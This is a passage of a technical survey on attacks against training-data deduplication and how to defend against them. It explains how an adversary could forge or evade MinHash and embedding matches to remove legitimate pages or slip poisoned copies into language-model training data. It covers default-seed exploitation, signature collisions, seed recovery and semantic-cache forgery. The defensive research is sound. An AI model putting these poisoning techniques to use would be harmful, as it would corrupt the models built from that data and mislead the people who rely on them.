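SemDeDup uses embeddings to deduplicate images or text. In the version that Tirumala and colleagues used for D4, a language model with 125 million parameters processes each document, and its internal values at the final token serve as the embedding. The k-means algorithm then groups the embeddings around central points. Within each group, SemDeDup removes documents whose embeddings are closer together than a set distance.

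Splitting a billion items into 10,000 equal groups would cut the number of comparisons from about 5 × 10^17 to about 5 × 10^13. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes using 10,000 groups to deduplicate video. Its pipeline keeps the highest-resolution version, as MONET's does, and removed about 30% of the training data.

After SemDeDup has removed a quarter of the documents, D4 sorts the rest into new groups and discards the documents nearest each group's centre, which are the most typical. In a test, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the remaining text reached the same prediction accuracy with about 20% fewer updates.

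These methods remove repetition that MinHash misses. The templated texts that remained in Tirumala and colleagues' data, such as shoe advertisements, formed dense groups of embeddings. *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a similar two-stage pipeline for web text, reports groups of up to hundreds of thousands of documents after the first stage. In the worst group, 99.96% of the documents were duplicates.

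Embeddings may also catch paraphrases. Compare the earlier sentence about the bridge with this one:

- Officials shut the crossing at the start of the week when inspectors discovered fractures.

The two sentences share no three-word shingle, so their Jaccard similarity is zero and MinHash will not match them. A good text encoder should place them close together because they mean almost the same thing. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) cites experiments by Silcock and colleagues in which neural detectors outperformed methods based on shared word sequences.

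Whether a pipeline would remove the paraphrase depends on its similarity threshold. *CuraWeb* gives 0.95 as a typical value, and a loose rewording could fall below that. Lowering the threshold would catch more rewordings but would also discard independent reports of the same event. The Heritage Pie documents would be a good test because they describe one invented dessert in different words. Cui and colleagues did not run an embedding-based detector on them.

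An attacker can vary the subject as well as the wording. A false claim posted in comments under 250 unrelated articles has little effect on each page's embedding or MinHash signature.

SemDeDup only compares items within the same group, so two close copies that fall into different groups both stay in the dataset. An attacker could try to steer copies into different groups, but the boundaries between groups depend on the whole dataset, and an outsider can only estimate them.

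An attacker could instead use D4's second step to remove a document that has no duplicate. If the attacker published enough pages on a narrow subject, k-means might place a centre among them, and a legitimate page near that centre would be among the first removed. The attacker's pages would have to differ enough that the first step didn't remove them. With 100,000 documents in an average group, moving a centre could take thousands of pages.

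### Altering images to change their embeddings

No published study appears to attack SemDeDup directly, or SSCD as part of a deduplication pipeline. The closest test of SSCD is in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026), which concerns registries that let people look up where an image came from. The paper compared 21 ways of recognising images in a registry of 98,985 pictures, mostly of products.

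SSCD handled ordinary editing much better than perceptual hashes did. When a crop kept the central 70% of an image's width and height, SSCD ranked the original first in 98% of cases, while PDQ never did. Across 35 kinds of edit, with each method's threshold set to allow one false match in ten million comparisons, SSCD found 71% of the edited copies, PDQ 50% and pHash 37%.

Large edits still defeated SSCD, and they required no knowledge of the network. At a somewhat different threshold, it recognised 99% of images when 1% of their area was edited, but only 33% when a quarter was edited. Placing an image inside a screenshot was even more effective, with the best of the 21 methods ranking the original first only 18% of the time. A poisoner could use either technique if the model still learns what the poisoner intends from the altered image.

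White-box gradient attacks work on SSCD, as they do on neural image hashes. Kazempourradi and colleagues evaded SSCD with every image they tried by changing each pixel value by at most 2 out of 255, an invisible change.

Forging a match took slightly larger changes. The researchers counted a forgery as successful only if the altered image's best match in the whole registry was the chosen target and the similarity was above the threshold. They succeeded 60% of the time with changes of up to 4 steps and 97% with changes of up to 8. SSCD's code and trained networks are public, and Aubin and colleagues name the exact version they used, so an attacker could prepare images offline for a pipeline like MONET's. The success rates might differ there, because the registry's threshold may not have been 0.75.

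To satisfy MONET's retention rule as well, the attacker could enlarge an attractive photograph and then adjust it to match the target. The invisible adjustments would probably have little effect on the photograph's aesthetic score.

### Making many copies that do not match each other

A poisoner could space copies around a central image, as Debenedetti and colleagues did in their privacy attack. In this arrangement, if each copy has a similarity of c to the centre, any two copies have a similarity of c², and an embedding of n numbers has room for n − 1 copies.

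SSCD represents each image with 512 numbers, so the formula allows up to 511 copies. With c = 0.85, any two copies would have a similarity of about 0.72, just below MONET's threshold of 0.75. The central image would match all of them, so a poisoner would leave it out of the dataset.

The arithmetic leaves room for 250 copies, but real images may not be able to reach those positions. Debenedetti and colleagues got eight copies per target into such positions by running 1,000 steps of gradient adjustment on each image. Their images were only 32 pixels wide, and their detector used MobileNetV3, a general-purpose network, instead of SSCD. A poisoner would also have to get the copies past pHash in a pipeline like MONET's.

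### Near-copies that evade a feature-based detector

*Data Duplication* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack on machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a finished model. The attacker adds near-copies of someone else's images to the training data, then asks the model's owner to unlearn those copies. Because the originals remain, the model may still recognise the copies, and the attacker can accuse the owner of failing to comply. In some cases, unlearning the copies also damages the model.

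To make the near-copies, the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that takes in an image and produces a new version of it. They trained it to minimise:

loss = feature difference − λ × pixel difference

The feature difference measures how much the internal numbers of a public image classifier, such as MobileNetV2, differ between the original and the copy. λ sets the weight of the pixel difference. The copies therefore stay close to the originals in the classifier's features while looking as different as possible.

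The detector compared features from another classifier, VGG16, and missed about half of the near-copies, even though they were built to have similar features. This is probably because images that are close together under one network can be further apart under another. The same effect should make forged matches less reliable when the attacker doesn't know which network the builder uses.

In the main experiments, the owner refused to unlearn images that the detector flagged as duplicates. The detector easily caught exact copies, so the model was unaffected. It missed near-copies, and the damage depended on how the owner removed them. The table shows results for 600 images from CIFAR-10. The last row comes from a separate test in which the owner also unlearned the originals of detected duplicates.

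| Unlearning method | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the copies | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Fisher forgetting (adding targeted noise to the model) | 68.1% | 68.2% |
| Relabelling (training on the copies with wrong labels) | 68.1% | 12.5% |
| Relabelling, then training on the remaining data | 69.1% | 65.6% |

The drop to 12.5% therefore comes mostly from relabelling, and further training reversed nearly all of it. Exact copies caused a similar drop when the owner did not check for duplicates. Ye and colleagues do not report what happens when an owner relabels 600 ordinary images, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage comes from duplication.

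They used different detectors for other kinds of data. In federated learning, where many participants train a shared model, the detector compared the internal numbers and outputs of the models that participants submitted. Near-copies of the shared model evaded it, and unlearning them cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.2% to 43.1%. For simulated environments used to train agents, they used cosine similarity to detect duplicates. They did not test SemDeDup, SSCD or perceptual hashes, so the 50% detection rate for images applies only to the VGG16 detector.

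### Forging matches between texts

Text is harder to adjust than an image because a word can't change by a tiny amount. An attacker can still use gradients to estimate which word substitutions would move the embedding towards a target, try the most promising ones, and keep the best.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, attacked semantic caches, which save a chatbot's answers along with embeddings of the questions. If a new question's embedding is close enough to a saved one, the cache returns the saved answer instead of running the model. The attacker writes a malicious prompt and adds a suffix that moves its embedding close to that of an innocent question. When another user asks the innocent question, the cache returns the answer to the malicious prompt.

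The researchers targeted 50 ordinary questions and allowed up to 1,000 search steps for each suffix. One version of the attack tested every candidate on the live cache, while the other tested candidates on a local substitute and used the live cache only for a final check.

| System | Match rate, testing on the live cache | Match rate, testing on a substitute first |
|---|---|---|
| GPTCache (open source) | 86.9% | 83.1% |
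| AWS Bedrock | 80.6% | 78.2% |
| Azure | 88.3% | 86.7% |

The attack also worked when the attacker did not know the embedding model. Across four public models, suffixes made for one model produced a match under another 64% of the time on average, with a range of 50% to 87%, compared with 92% to 94% when the models were the same. Adding a secret string to every prompt before computing its embedding lowered the match rate by at most 21 percentage points.

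These results show that an attacker can forge embedding matches between texts with different meanings, but several differences limit what they imply for training data:

- **Feedback:** The attacker can tell from the response time whether a cache has found a match. A deduplication pipeline gives no such signal, although an attacker who knows the embedding model can compute the similarity offline.
- **Length:** A short suffix can change the embedding of a one-sentence prompt more easily than that of a 500-word page. But an attacker who publishes a page controls all of its text. D4's use of the final token may also give a suffix at the end of a page unusual influence.
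- **Filters:** Suffixes of this kind often read like gibberish. Zhang, Liu and colleagues included a penalty for unnatural text in their search, but did not test the results against the quality filters that dataset builders use.
- **Retention:** A cache returns the answer that is already stored, so the attacker only has to get there first. In deduplication, the forged page has to win under whatever rule the builder has chosen.

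An attacker who wants to replace a document with a false version may not need a suffix. They could paraphrase an article and change one important fact. MinHash would probably treat the paraphrase as a new document, but an embedding-based detector might match it to the original because nearly all of the meaning is the same. Adding embeddings to a pipeline could therefore let attackers replace documents with paraphrases as well as with altered copies.

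*Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) tests a defence for semantic caches that looks for signs that a prompt contains extra material unrelated to the question it matches. When set to block about 5% of legitimate matches, the defence cut the success rate of a gradient attack designed to evade it from 58.7% to 8.7%. Wrongly rejecting a match would do less harm in deduplication than in many security systems, since it only leaves an extra copy in the dataset. However, the defence would also help a poisoner whose copies are meant to look unrelated.

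## Keeping the hash functions secret

An attacker has to know the hash functions to forge a match in one MinHash band, because the functions determine which of the target's shingles supply the band's values. A builder can block this attack by choosing the functions at random and keeping them secret. Secrecy does much less to stop evasion, though. An attacker who sees enough signatures or results may also be able to work out the functions.

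The estimates below without a named source are calculated from the MinHash formula, mostly for FineWeb's setting of 14 bands of 8 hashes each. Nobody appears to have tested these estimates on a running pipeline.

### Why the order of choice matters

The formula 1 − (1 − s^r)^b gives the chance that two documents match when the program draws its hash functions at random after the documents are fixed. For any given pair, most draws give the right result and a few give the wrong one. If the functions are fixed first, an attacker can look for a pair that produces the wrong result, as in the forged matches described earlier.

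Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space*, point out that the usual guarantees also assume that no query depends on the answers to earlier ones. So an attacker who initially knows nothing about the hash functions could still learn about them from the program's answers.

The guarantee requires the text to be independent of the hash functions, and secrecy is only one way to achieve that. A builder can also draw the functions after the crawl has finished. They could then become public the next day without harming that run, because nobody can rewrite pages the crawler has already collected.

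### What default seeds give away

A program generates its hash functions from a seed, a starting number for its random number generator. datasketch, a Python library for MinHash, computes each value in two steps:

1. It hashes the shingle with SHA-1 and keeps 32 bits of the result, a number h.
2. For each MinHash function, it calculates (a × h + b) mod (2^61 − 1) and keeps the last 32 bits. The seed determines the random numbers a and b.

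The default seed is 1, and the same seed produces the same functions on any computer. Cerebras's deduplication code for SlimPajama sets no seed, so it uses the default. Daft, a data-processing library, also defaults to 1. The source code for ModelScope's Data-Juicer deduplicator sets the seed to 42, and NVIDIA also defaults to 42 to make signatures reproducible.

The example configuration in *Duplodocus CLI*, a guide to a deduplication tool from Olmo developer Ai2, uses a seed of 42 and 26 bands of 11. *Olmo 3* describes the same band settings. This doesn't prove that the Olmo 3 run used 42, but an attacker would try it first. An attacker wouldn't need to guess for FineWeb, because the *FineWeb* report directs readers to the exact scripts in the repository of datatrove, Hugging Face's processing library.

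With a public seed, an attacker can compute the signature of any public page and see which shingle supplies each value. They can also remove pages without studying them individually. They can search a million ordinary five-word phrases for the one with the smallest value under each of the eight functions in one band. The eight phrases fit into a comment of about 40 words. On a page with 1,000 other shingles, they supply all eight of the band's values with probability (1,000,000/1,001,000)^8, or about 99%.

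Nearly all pages with that comment would then match one another in that band, regardless of their other content. A pipeline that accepts a match in a single band and keeps one document per cluster would discard all but one of the matching pages. The comment would have to survive text extraction, as 71.9% of comments did in Graf and colleagues' test. If the hash functions were secret, the attacker could not find the phrases.

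### Drawing a fresh secret

The simplest remedy is to draw a new random seed for each run and keep it out of the published code. All the machines in a run must share the seed, but FineWeb, for example, could use a different one for each snapshot because it deduplicates each snapshot separately. To let others reproduce the dataset, its builder can publish the seed afterwards, provided no later run uses it.

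Changing the hash functions makes old signatures useless for checking new documents, because two signatures are comparable only if the same functions produced them. datasketch gives an error if their seeds differ. Ahmadian and Cohen (2024), in *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, note that systems which combine such sketches (short random summaries of sets) usually keep the same random functions throughout for this reason. PUFFER, which checks new documents against the stored band values of earlier releases, would have to recompute those values for more than 30 billion documents, and could not do so where the builder has deleted the text.

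A secret seed may also be too short to resist guessing. datasketch passes its seed to a NumPy random number generator that accepts only 2^32 seeds (about 4.3 billion), according to the source code of Ray, another data-processing library. An attacker who obtained the signature of one known document could try them all. If each seed took 10 microseconds to test, the search would take about 12 hours on one processor core.

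A longer seed would not fix another weakness in datasketch. The seed affects only the second step, so two shingles with the same 32-bit SHA-1 value get the same MinHash values under every seed. An attacker can exploit this by writing a page of made-up words:

1. The attacker lists the SHA-1 values of the target's 500 shingles.
2. They write four words, then try invented fifth words until the five-word shingle has a value on the list. The first success takes about 8.6 million attempts.
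3. They add a sixth word in the same way, so that words two to six form another shingle with a value on the list, and continue until they have covered all 500.

This takes about 29 billion SHA-1 calculations, which an ordinary computer could finish in hours. The resulting 504 nonsense words would have exactly the same signature as the target, whatever the seed. A quality filter should reject the page, but a pipeline that removes duplicates first might already have discarded the target.

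To close both gaps, a builder can replace the first step with a keyed hash, a cryptographic hash that takes a long secret key as well as the shingle. datasketch accepts a custom hash function, so this requires little new code. However, before comparing two signatures, the library checks that their seeds and lengths match but not that the first step used the same hash function. If a builder changes the key but leaves the seed at 1, datasketch will compare old and new signatures without an error, and the results will be meaningless. Daft uses its seed in the first step as well, but its default hash, MurmurHash3, isn't cryptographic and offers less protection than a keyed hash.

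### What secrecy does to each attack

Secrecy works best against forged matches. An attacker who doesn't know the hash functions can't tell which eight shingles to copy, and can make a match more likely only by raising the true similarity between their page and the target. The table assumes that the target and the attacker's page each have 500 shingles.

| Shingles copied from the target | Similarity | Chance of a match under secret functions |
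|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 1 in 4 × 10^15 |
| 100 | 11% | 1 in 3 million |
| 200 | 25% | 1 in 4,700 |
| 300 | 43% | 1.6% |
| 400 | 67% | 43% |

An attacker could still publish many pages and hope that one matches. If 4,700 pages each copied a different set of 200 shingles, on average about one would match. That is much more work than publishing one crafted page, and thousands of partial copies would be easier to notice.

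Keeping the hash functions secret does almost nothing against an attack that uses an altered copy, because the copy is so similar to the original that the two will match under practically any functions. The same is true of pages that share a long template and of copies that inflate a document's apparent popularity. Substring removal doesn't use random functions, so secrecy also can't stop an attacker from getting a passage deleted by quoting it elsewhere.

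Evasion by rewording works under any seed because it lowers the true similarity. The earlier estimate, that about 35 changes in each 504-word copy would get nearly all of 250 copies past FineWeb's setting, already assumed that the attacker did not know the functions. Secrecy only takes away two shortcuts:

- **Placing changes precisely:** With the functions, 14 changes are enough to guarantee that a copy won't match the original. Without them, a copy with 14 changes would match about 79% of the time.
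- **Discarding drafts that match:** With 20 changes per copy, an attacker who can test drafts can publish 250 copies that all survive. One who can't test them would keep somewhat more than 60 of 250.

The attacker can make up for both by changing about 15 more words in each copy, which takes little effort if a language model does the rewriting.

Common image hashes such as pHash and PDQ have no random functions to hide. With embeddings, a builder can keep the neural network private or add a secret string to every text, but most forged matches in the semantic-cache experiments still worked against each measure.

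### Learning from the program's answers

Kapralov and colleagues show how an attacker can make LSH miss a near-copy without knowing the hash functions. They study bit strings and measure distance by the number of differing bits. Each hash function reads a few randomly chosen positions, and two strings match if, for at least one function, they agree on every position it reads. If a stored string is within distance r of the query, the program should return a stored string within distance cr, where c is greater than 1.

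The attacker starts near a known stored string, z, and repeats three steps:

1. They flip more and more bits of the query, moving it away from z, until the program no longer returns z.
2. The last bit flipped must be one that every function still matching the query to z had read. The attacker undoes the other flips and keeps that one.
3. At least one function has now stopped matching. The attacker goes back to step 1 until none is left.

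The result is a string within distance r of z that the program fails to match to z. Binary search finds the critical bit quickly in each round, so the number of queries in the whole attack grows at most in proportion to log(cr) times λ, where λ measures how many hash functions the builder uses relative to a baseline for a dataset of that size. A larger λ makes a miss less likely, but while the number of random queries needed to find one grows exponentially with λ, the number the adaptive attack needs grows only in proportion to λ.

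The proof applies only under narrow conditions, and it guarantees the attack only about a one-in-four chance of success. Every other stored string must be at least 2cr away from z, and λ + 1 can be at most about n^(1/8)/59, where n is the number of stored strings. Even with λ = 1, this requires about 4 × 10^16 strings, far more than the number of documents in any training set.

The experiments are therefore better evidence about practical systems. The attack needed far fewer queries than random sampling, except when λ was very small. But on most of the datasets tested, including handwritten digits and website visits, it reliably found misses only at distances well beyond r. Kapralov and colleagues suggest that increasing λ may be enough to stop the attack.

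The same search should work on MinHash. A 504-word document has room for 100 spaced changes, so binary search needs about seven queries per round. With 14 bands, there are at most 14 rounds. After about 98 queries, the attacker would have a copy that evades detection with no more than 14 changes. That is only about 20 fewer changes than ordinary rewording needs.

An attacker would gain more from learning how to forge a match. If they stop when only one band still matches, they can test each remaining place in the document separately and find the eight or so that supply that band's values. This would take fewer than 200 queries, but about 90 would have to be made one after another. If each had to wait for a monthly crawl, those 90 would take more than seven years.

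Ahmadian and Cohen's work on a related problem shows that an attacker doesn't always have to wait between queries. They attacked cardinality sketches, which estimate the number of different items in a set from a few extreme hash values. Some of these sketches are MinHash signatures. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker chooses a fixed collection of items.
2. They submit many random halves of the collection in one batch and record the estimated size of each.
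3. They score every item by the average result for the sets that included it, then sort the items by score.

The sketch greatly overestimates the size of a set made of items from one end of the list, and underestimates the size of a set made of items from the other end. With HyperLogLog, the most widely used of these sketches, a single batch of queries consistently produced errors of about 40%. The batch contained four queries for each value in the sketch, which would be 448 queries for a sketch with 112 values, the length of a FineWeb signature.

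Deduplication gives the attacker less information than a size estimate would, because it reveals only whether a page survived. Ahmadian and Cohen also describe an attack that needs to know only whether a set's size is above or below a certain range. It takes several batches and roughly k² queries, or about 12,500 for 112 values. Neither attack was designed to forge duplicates, so these numbers only indicate the possible scale.

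### Hiding the functions with differential privacy

A system that answers many queries can protect its hash functions by building several independent LSH structures. The simplest method uses each structure once and discards it, so T queries need T structures. In *On Differential Privacy for Adaptively Solving Search Problems via Sketching*, Feng, Feng and colleagues (2025) reduce this number by treating the hash functions as the private data. The system answers each query from a random sample of the structures, and its answers reveal little about any one of them.

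This requires about √T × s structures, ignoring logarithmic factors, where s is the maximum number of near neighbours per query. For 10,000 queries with at most 10 near neighbours each, that is about 1,000 structures instead of 10,000. With 100 near neighbours, the advantage disappears. Web data contains clusters of more than 1,000 near-duplicates, so the method is poorly suited to deduplication.

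Kapralov and colleagues tested two simpler defences that also spread queries over several structures. The better one returned a match if any of the sampled structures found one. It resisted their attack better than ordinary LSH with the same number of hash functions, and often better than ordinary LSH with more. The other, based on differential privacy, added random noise to a vote among the structures. It revealed less to the attacker but missed more genuine matches, which in deduplication would leave more duplicates in the dataset.

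These defences address only missed matches. The structures in both papers check the true distance before returning anything, so a forged match would fail even if the attacker knew every function. A builder who processes a corpus in one batch can use far fewer resources by choosing a new secret for each run, which makes past answers useless to an attacker.

### What published signatures reveal

Publishing signatures can undo the benefit of keeping the functions secret. *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!* explains that this is because a hash that can measure how similar two items are must also contain information about them. In its MinHash experiment on taxi journeys in Porto, researchers who knew the functions used the hashes stored by checkpoints to narrow each taxi's route to about 10% of the city's area on average.

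An attacker who has many signatures and the matching documents may not need the hash functions. In the earlier example, the Monday sentence's value under hash 2 was 12 and came from "closed the bridge". In a large collection, every document with a 12 in that place would contain the same phrase, apart from rare coincidences. The attacker can list the shingles these documents share, and if they share only one, it must be the source of the value. Repeating this for the eight values in a band reveals which phrases to copy. A keyed hash would not prevent this, because the attacker never has to compute it.

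Simple formulas can also reveal the secret itself. *Hashrope* (Syed, Alsulami and Silaghi, 2026) describes a system that identifies repeated text using fingerprints based on a number x. Accidental matches are extremely unlikely for text chosen without knowing x, but only while both x and the fingerprints stay secret. The fingerprint of a two-byte string gives a linear equation in x, so anyone who knows the string and its fingerprint can solve for x. Although it discards some bits, datasketch's second step is also linear, so a builder should not rely on it to hide a and b.

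Some builders publish signatures. In the online discussion *FineWeb and Redpajamav2 deduplication*, PereLluis13 notes that RedPajama v2, a large open web dataset, came with MinHash signatures and left the LSH step to its users. An attacker can't add pages to a finished dataset, but there is a risk if its publisher uses the same hash functions for a later crawl. A developer who wants secret functions would have to compute new signatures from the text.

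### Whether attackers see the results

An attacker gets almost no feedback from a company that releases neither its data nor its signatures. They could query the finished model to find out whether it had learned a planted text, as Debenedetti and colleagues did with images, but each test would take months and the results would be unreliable.

Open datasets give an attacker more information, because anyone can search a release to see which planted pages survived. According to the project page *fineweb 2*, FineWeb2 also stores the size of each surviving document's cluster as minhash_cluster_size, so an attacker can see how many captured pages were clustered with their own.

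The absence of a page is weaker evidence, because the crawler may have missed it or a filter may have rejected it. An attacker could allow for this by planting similar pages with no near-copies and checking how many survive.

This feedback would be enough to recover a 32-bit seed that a builder had kept secret but reused. Under FineWeb's setting, two copies of a 504-word document, each with 10 independent changes, match about 48% of the time. An attacker could plant 40 such pairs, each based on a different document. Each result would rule out about half of the possible seeds, so 40 reliable results would almost certainly leave only the right one. Testing every seed against the results would take about 15 days on one processor core, at 0.3 milliseconds per seed. The attacker would need more pairs if some pages were missing, but all the pairs could go into the same crawl.

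A long random key would prevent this search, and changing the key for each release would make an attacker's results from one release useless against the next. A builder who compares new documents with a stored history can't change the key so easily. That builder could remove cluster sizes from public releases to give attackers less information, but this would also prevent other developers from using those sizes to weight documents.

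## Verifying matches and auditing the whole stage

Even if an attacker knows the hash functions, a builder can stop most forged matches by comparing the documents themselves before deleting one. The hash match is then used only to pick pairs to check. A page that shares eight phrases with its target may match it in one band, but a direct comparison shows that the rest differs.

Estimates below without a named source come from the MinHash formula and published settings.

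### Comparing the documents before deleting one

Builders usually make this comparison with exact Jaccard similarity or with edit similarity, which counts the words that would have to change. The two measures can give different results. The table compares the earlier sentence "The city closed the bridge on Monday after engineers found cracks" with two others.

| Second sentence | Jaccard similarity, three-word shingles | Edit similarity, in words |
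|---|---|---|
| The city closed the bridge on Tuesday after engineers found cracks. | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| The museum closed the bridge exhibit after engineers found mice. | 0.13 | 0.64 |

With a threshold of 0.8, edit similarity accepts the Tuesday sentence as a duplicate and rejects the museum sentence, while Jaccard similarity rejects both. A full-length forged page has so little in common with its target that it fails both tests by a wide margin.

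An attacker's page has to resemble its target to pass verification. Altered copies and notices that share a long template still pass. The same approach works for images, where even a certified hash's guarantee covers only small changes.

Verification can only reject matches, so it never finds a copy that the bands missed. But it lets a builder use looser bands without deleting more unrelated documents. The 16 bands of 4 in *SomaliWeb v1* match 99.98% of pairs at the pipeline's similarity threshold of 0.80, while FineWeb's bands match only 92% of such pairs. SomaliWeb's bands also match 64% of pairs at a similarity of 0.5, which the exact comparison then discards.

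Looser bands catch reworded copies only if the second test accepts the matches. Suppose an attacker publishes 250 copies of the 504-word document, each with 35 changed words. At least 238 would survive deduplication at FineWeb's setting. With 16 bands of 4 and the same five-word shingles, each copy would match about 20 others on average, and only about 25 copies would survive if the program accepted every match. A Jaccard test at 0.8 would reject all those matches because the similarity between copies is only 0.27, but an edit test at 0.8 would accept them because about 87% of the words in two copies are still the same.

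Loose bands followed by an edit test therefore give some protection against evasion. But an attacker can get past the edit test by changing about 53 words per copy instead of 35, or by having a language model rewrite the text. Loose bands also make the program compare many pairs of ordinary pages that share boilerplate.

### The Beam pipeline

*Beam Model Technical Report* describes how the company Reflection prepared data for Beam, an open-weight language model. Its web pipeline started with 245 billion raw pages and removed duplicates as follows:

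1. The program extracted the text of each page, computed its MD5 hash and discarded exact copies. This left 97 billion documents.
2. It sorted the documents into mathematics, code, other science and engineering, general English, and other languages, then looked for near-duplicates within each group.
3. It computed MinHash signatures from overlapping runs of tokens and used LSH to nominate candidate pairs.
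4. It compared each candidate pair by token-level edit distance.
5. If a pair was similar enough, it removed the lower-ranked document, using source priority, document quality and fixed tie-breaking rules.

Near-duplicate removal cut Reflection's web text, excluding other languages, from 111.0 trillion tokens to 52.7 trillion. If 1% of the removed tokens were false matches, Reflection would have lost more than 500 billion tokens of legitimate text.

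To limit computation, the pipeline removed some documents by rank without the full edit-distance test. These were in highly repetitive clusters or were very long, the cases where the test takes the most computation. With the standard method, comparing two documents takes about 250,000 steps if each has 500 tokens and 2.5 billion if each has 50,000. A cluster of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 pairs.

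An attacker would look for targets among long documents and templated clusters, because these are also the easiest to match. The attacker's page would still have to outrank the target, but it might if both were ordinary web pages and it scored higher for quality. Reflection does not report such an attack, and the exception may cover few documents. A builder with a similar rule should count the removals it causes and test them separately.

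Faster checks could replace the exception. Computing exact Jaccard similarity takes time roughly proportional to the documents' length, so it remains practical for long ones. In a large cluster, the program can compare each document only with the one it plans to keep, which takes 999 comparisons for 1,000 documents. If even that takes too long, it can keep the unverified documents and accept some duplicates.

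For post-training, where the collection is smaller, Reflection computed the exact Jaccard similarity of every candidate pair, using runs of seven characters. It removed a training example as a duplicate of another only if their similarity was at least 0.95. This makes false matches unlikely, but about seven one-word changes would let a 3,000-character copy avoid removal. Reflection notes that even with exact verification, the program can miss near-duplicates, and that paraphrases and translations can escape.

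### Comparing signatures instead of texts

Some programs save time by comparing the candidates' whole MinHash signatures. *FED* (Son, Kim and Lee, 2025) describes a fast deduplication system that uses 128 values per document and requires more than 80% of them to agree. This check, like a similar one in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, rejects the match if a page was forged to agree in only one band.

However, a signature comparison is only as reliable as its hash functions. The page of made-up words described earlier exploits datasketch's 32-bit first step to get the same signature as its target, so it would pass. Comparing the texts themselves would expose it. FED's hash functions produce only about 4.3 million different values, so different shingles often share one. Son and colleagues say that MinHash doesn't need to resist reverse engineering because it has no security purpose. That is reasonable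 for ordinary duplicates, but not when someone is trying to forge a match.

Programs also save time by not comparing every pair of documents in a bucket. According to Son and colleagues, SlimPajama's code compares each new document only with the first one in its bucket, and NVIDIA's NeMo Curator uses one reference document per bucket. *Towards EnergyGPT* describes choosing about 10% of each bucket as reference documents.

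This loses few ordinary duplicates. In a test on a million news documents, comparing every pair of signatures found 289,229 documents with near-duplicates, and a corrected version of SlimPajama's code found 288,683. But an attacker who knew the hash functions could plant a decoy that entered the bucket first. The program would compare the poisoned copies with the decoy instead of with each other and keep them all. The attacker would need to do this in every band the copies share, and nobody appears to have tried it.

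FED closes this gap by comparing every pair in a bucket. In a run on 1.2 trillion tokens, these comparisons took 93% of the roughly six-hour runtime.

### Which error each measure reduces

Adjusting a threshold to catch more duplicates can lead to a high rate of false matches. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool that *The New York Times* built for about 2.7 million pages of documents released by the US Department of Justice. The tool combined a text embedding with a perceptual hash of each page to hide repeated pages from reporters. The team later checked 400 pairs by hand and estimated the method's accuracy at three thresholds.

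| Similarity threshold | Flagged pages that were true duplicates | True duplicates found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 64% | 26% |
| 0.92 (used in practice) | 28% | 86% |
| 0.80 | 8% | 100% |

Many of the false matches were different records that used the same form. In a newsroom, a false match hides a page from one search, and a reporter can still find it. At the same error rate, a training pipeline would permanently delete more legitimate pages than duplicates.

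The next table shows how common changes to a text pipeline affect the two errors.

| Change | Legitimate documents removed by false matches | Reworded copies kept |
|---|---|---|
| Compare texts before removal | Far fewer | No fewer, and more if the test is strict |
| Loosen the bands without comparing texts | More | Fewer |
| Loosen the bands and require high Jaccard similarity | Few | Only slightly fewer |
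| Loosen the bands and require high edit similarity | Few | Fewer, until the attacker rewrites more |
| Keep the hash functions secret | Fewer forged matches, same number of accidental ones | Almost no change |

### Detectors that keep no documents

Verification requires access to both documents, and some memory-saving systems cannot supply the earlier one. *LSHBloom* replaces the usual index with one Bloom filter per band. A Bloom filter is a long row of bits, all initially 0. To add an item, the program hashes it to several positions and sets those bits to 1. To look up an item, it checks whether all of that item's bits are 1.

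LSHBloom marks a new document as a duplicate if one of its bands is already in the filter. An earlier document probably had the same band, but the filter doesn't record which one. An auditor therefore has no earlier text to compare with the new document and can't tell whether the match was genuine.

For 10 billion documents, the paper estimates that the filters would need 590 gigabytes, compared with 46 terabytes for an ordinary index. It also shows how to control the filters' own errors. If each of b filters gives a false positive with probability p, the overall false-positive probability is 1 − (1 − p)^b. At an overall rate of 10^-10, the filters would wrongly flag about one document in 10 billion. Yang and colleagues found that the false-positive rate rises once a filter holds more items than its builder planned for.

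LSHBloom may also produce false matches because it stores only the total of the values in each band, and different values can have the same total. An attacker who knows the hash functions can look for a page that matches this way without copying a single phrase.

Accidental matches may be more common than the paper assumes. Its estimate of one in 4.3 billion per band for 32-bit values requires the totals to be spread evenly, but they bunch together because MinHash keeps the smallest value for each function. For two unrelated 500-shingle documents and bands of 14 values, the chance is about one in 110 million. With nine bands and 39 million such documents, each document would have about three accidental matches. The risk is negligible if the values have a full 64 bits, but datasketch's have 32. Hashing a band's values together, as Yang and colleagues do in PUFFER, avoids the problem.

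A builder can still verify LSHBloom's matches by going through the corpus twice. On the first pass, the program sets aside the flagged documents and records which bands matched. On the second, it finds the earlier documents that share those bands and compares the texts. This requires keeping the original corpus on disk, and the memory savings shrink if the filters flag a large share of the documents.

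### Planting test copies

An audit should begin with documents that the builder already knows deduplication should keep or remove. The builder adds harmless test texts to a private copy of the crawl, runs deduplication and uses the texts' document IDs to count how many remain. The texts never go online, and the builder deletes them before training.

The next table gives a set of tests for one FineWeb snapshot, with the results that the earlier estimates predict.

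| Planted documents | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| 250 copies of a 504-word text, 1 word changed in each | 1 copy survives |
| The same, 20 words changed in each | Somewhat more than 60 survive |
| The same, 35 words changed in each | At least 238 survive |
| 250 unrelated 400-word pages containing the same 100-word passage | All 250 survive |
| 100 ordinary documents, each with an unrelated page forged to match it in one band | About 50 of the ordinary documents disappear |

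The results show how much rewording lets a copy escape removal. If they differ greatly from the prediction, there may be a mistake in the settings. For example, if a builder had swapped the two numbers in RefinedWeb's setting, nearly all the copies in the first row would survive. The builder should repeat each test with several base texts, including very long ones, and spread some copies across different parts of the corpus.

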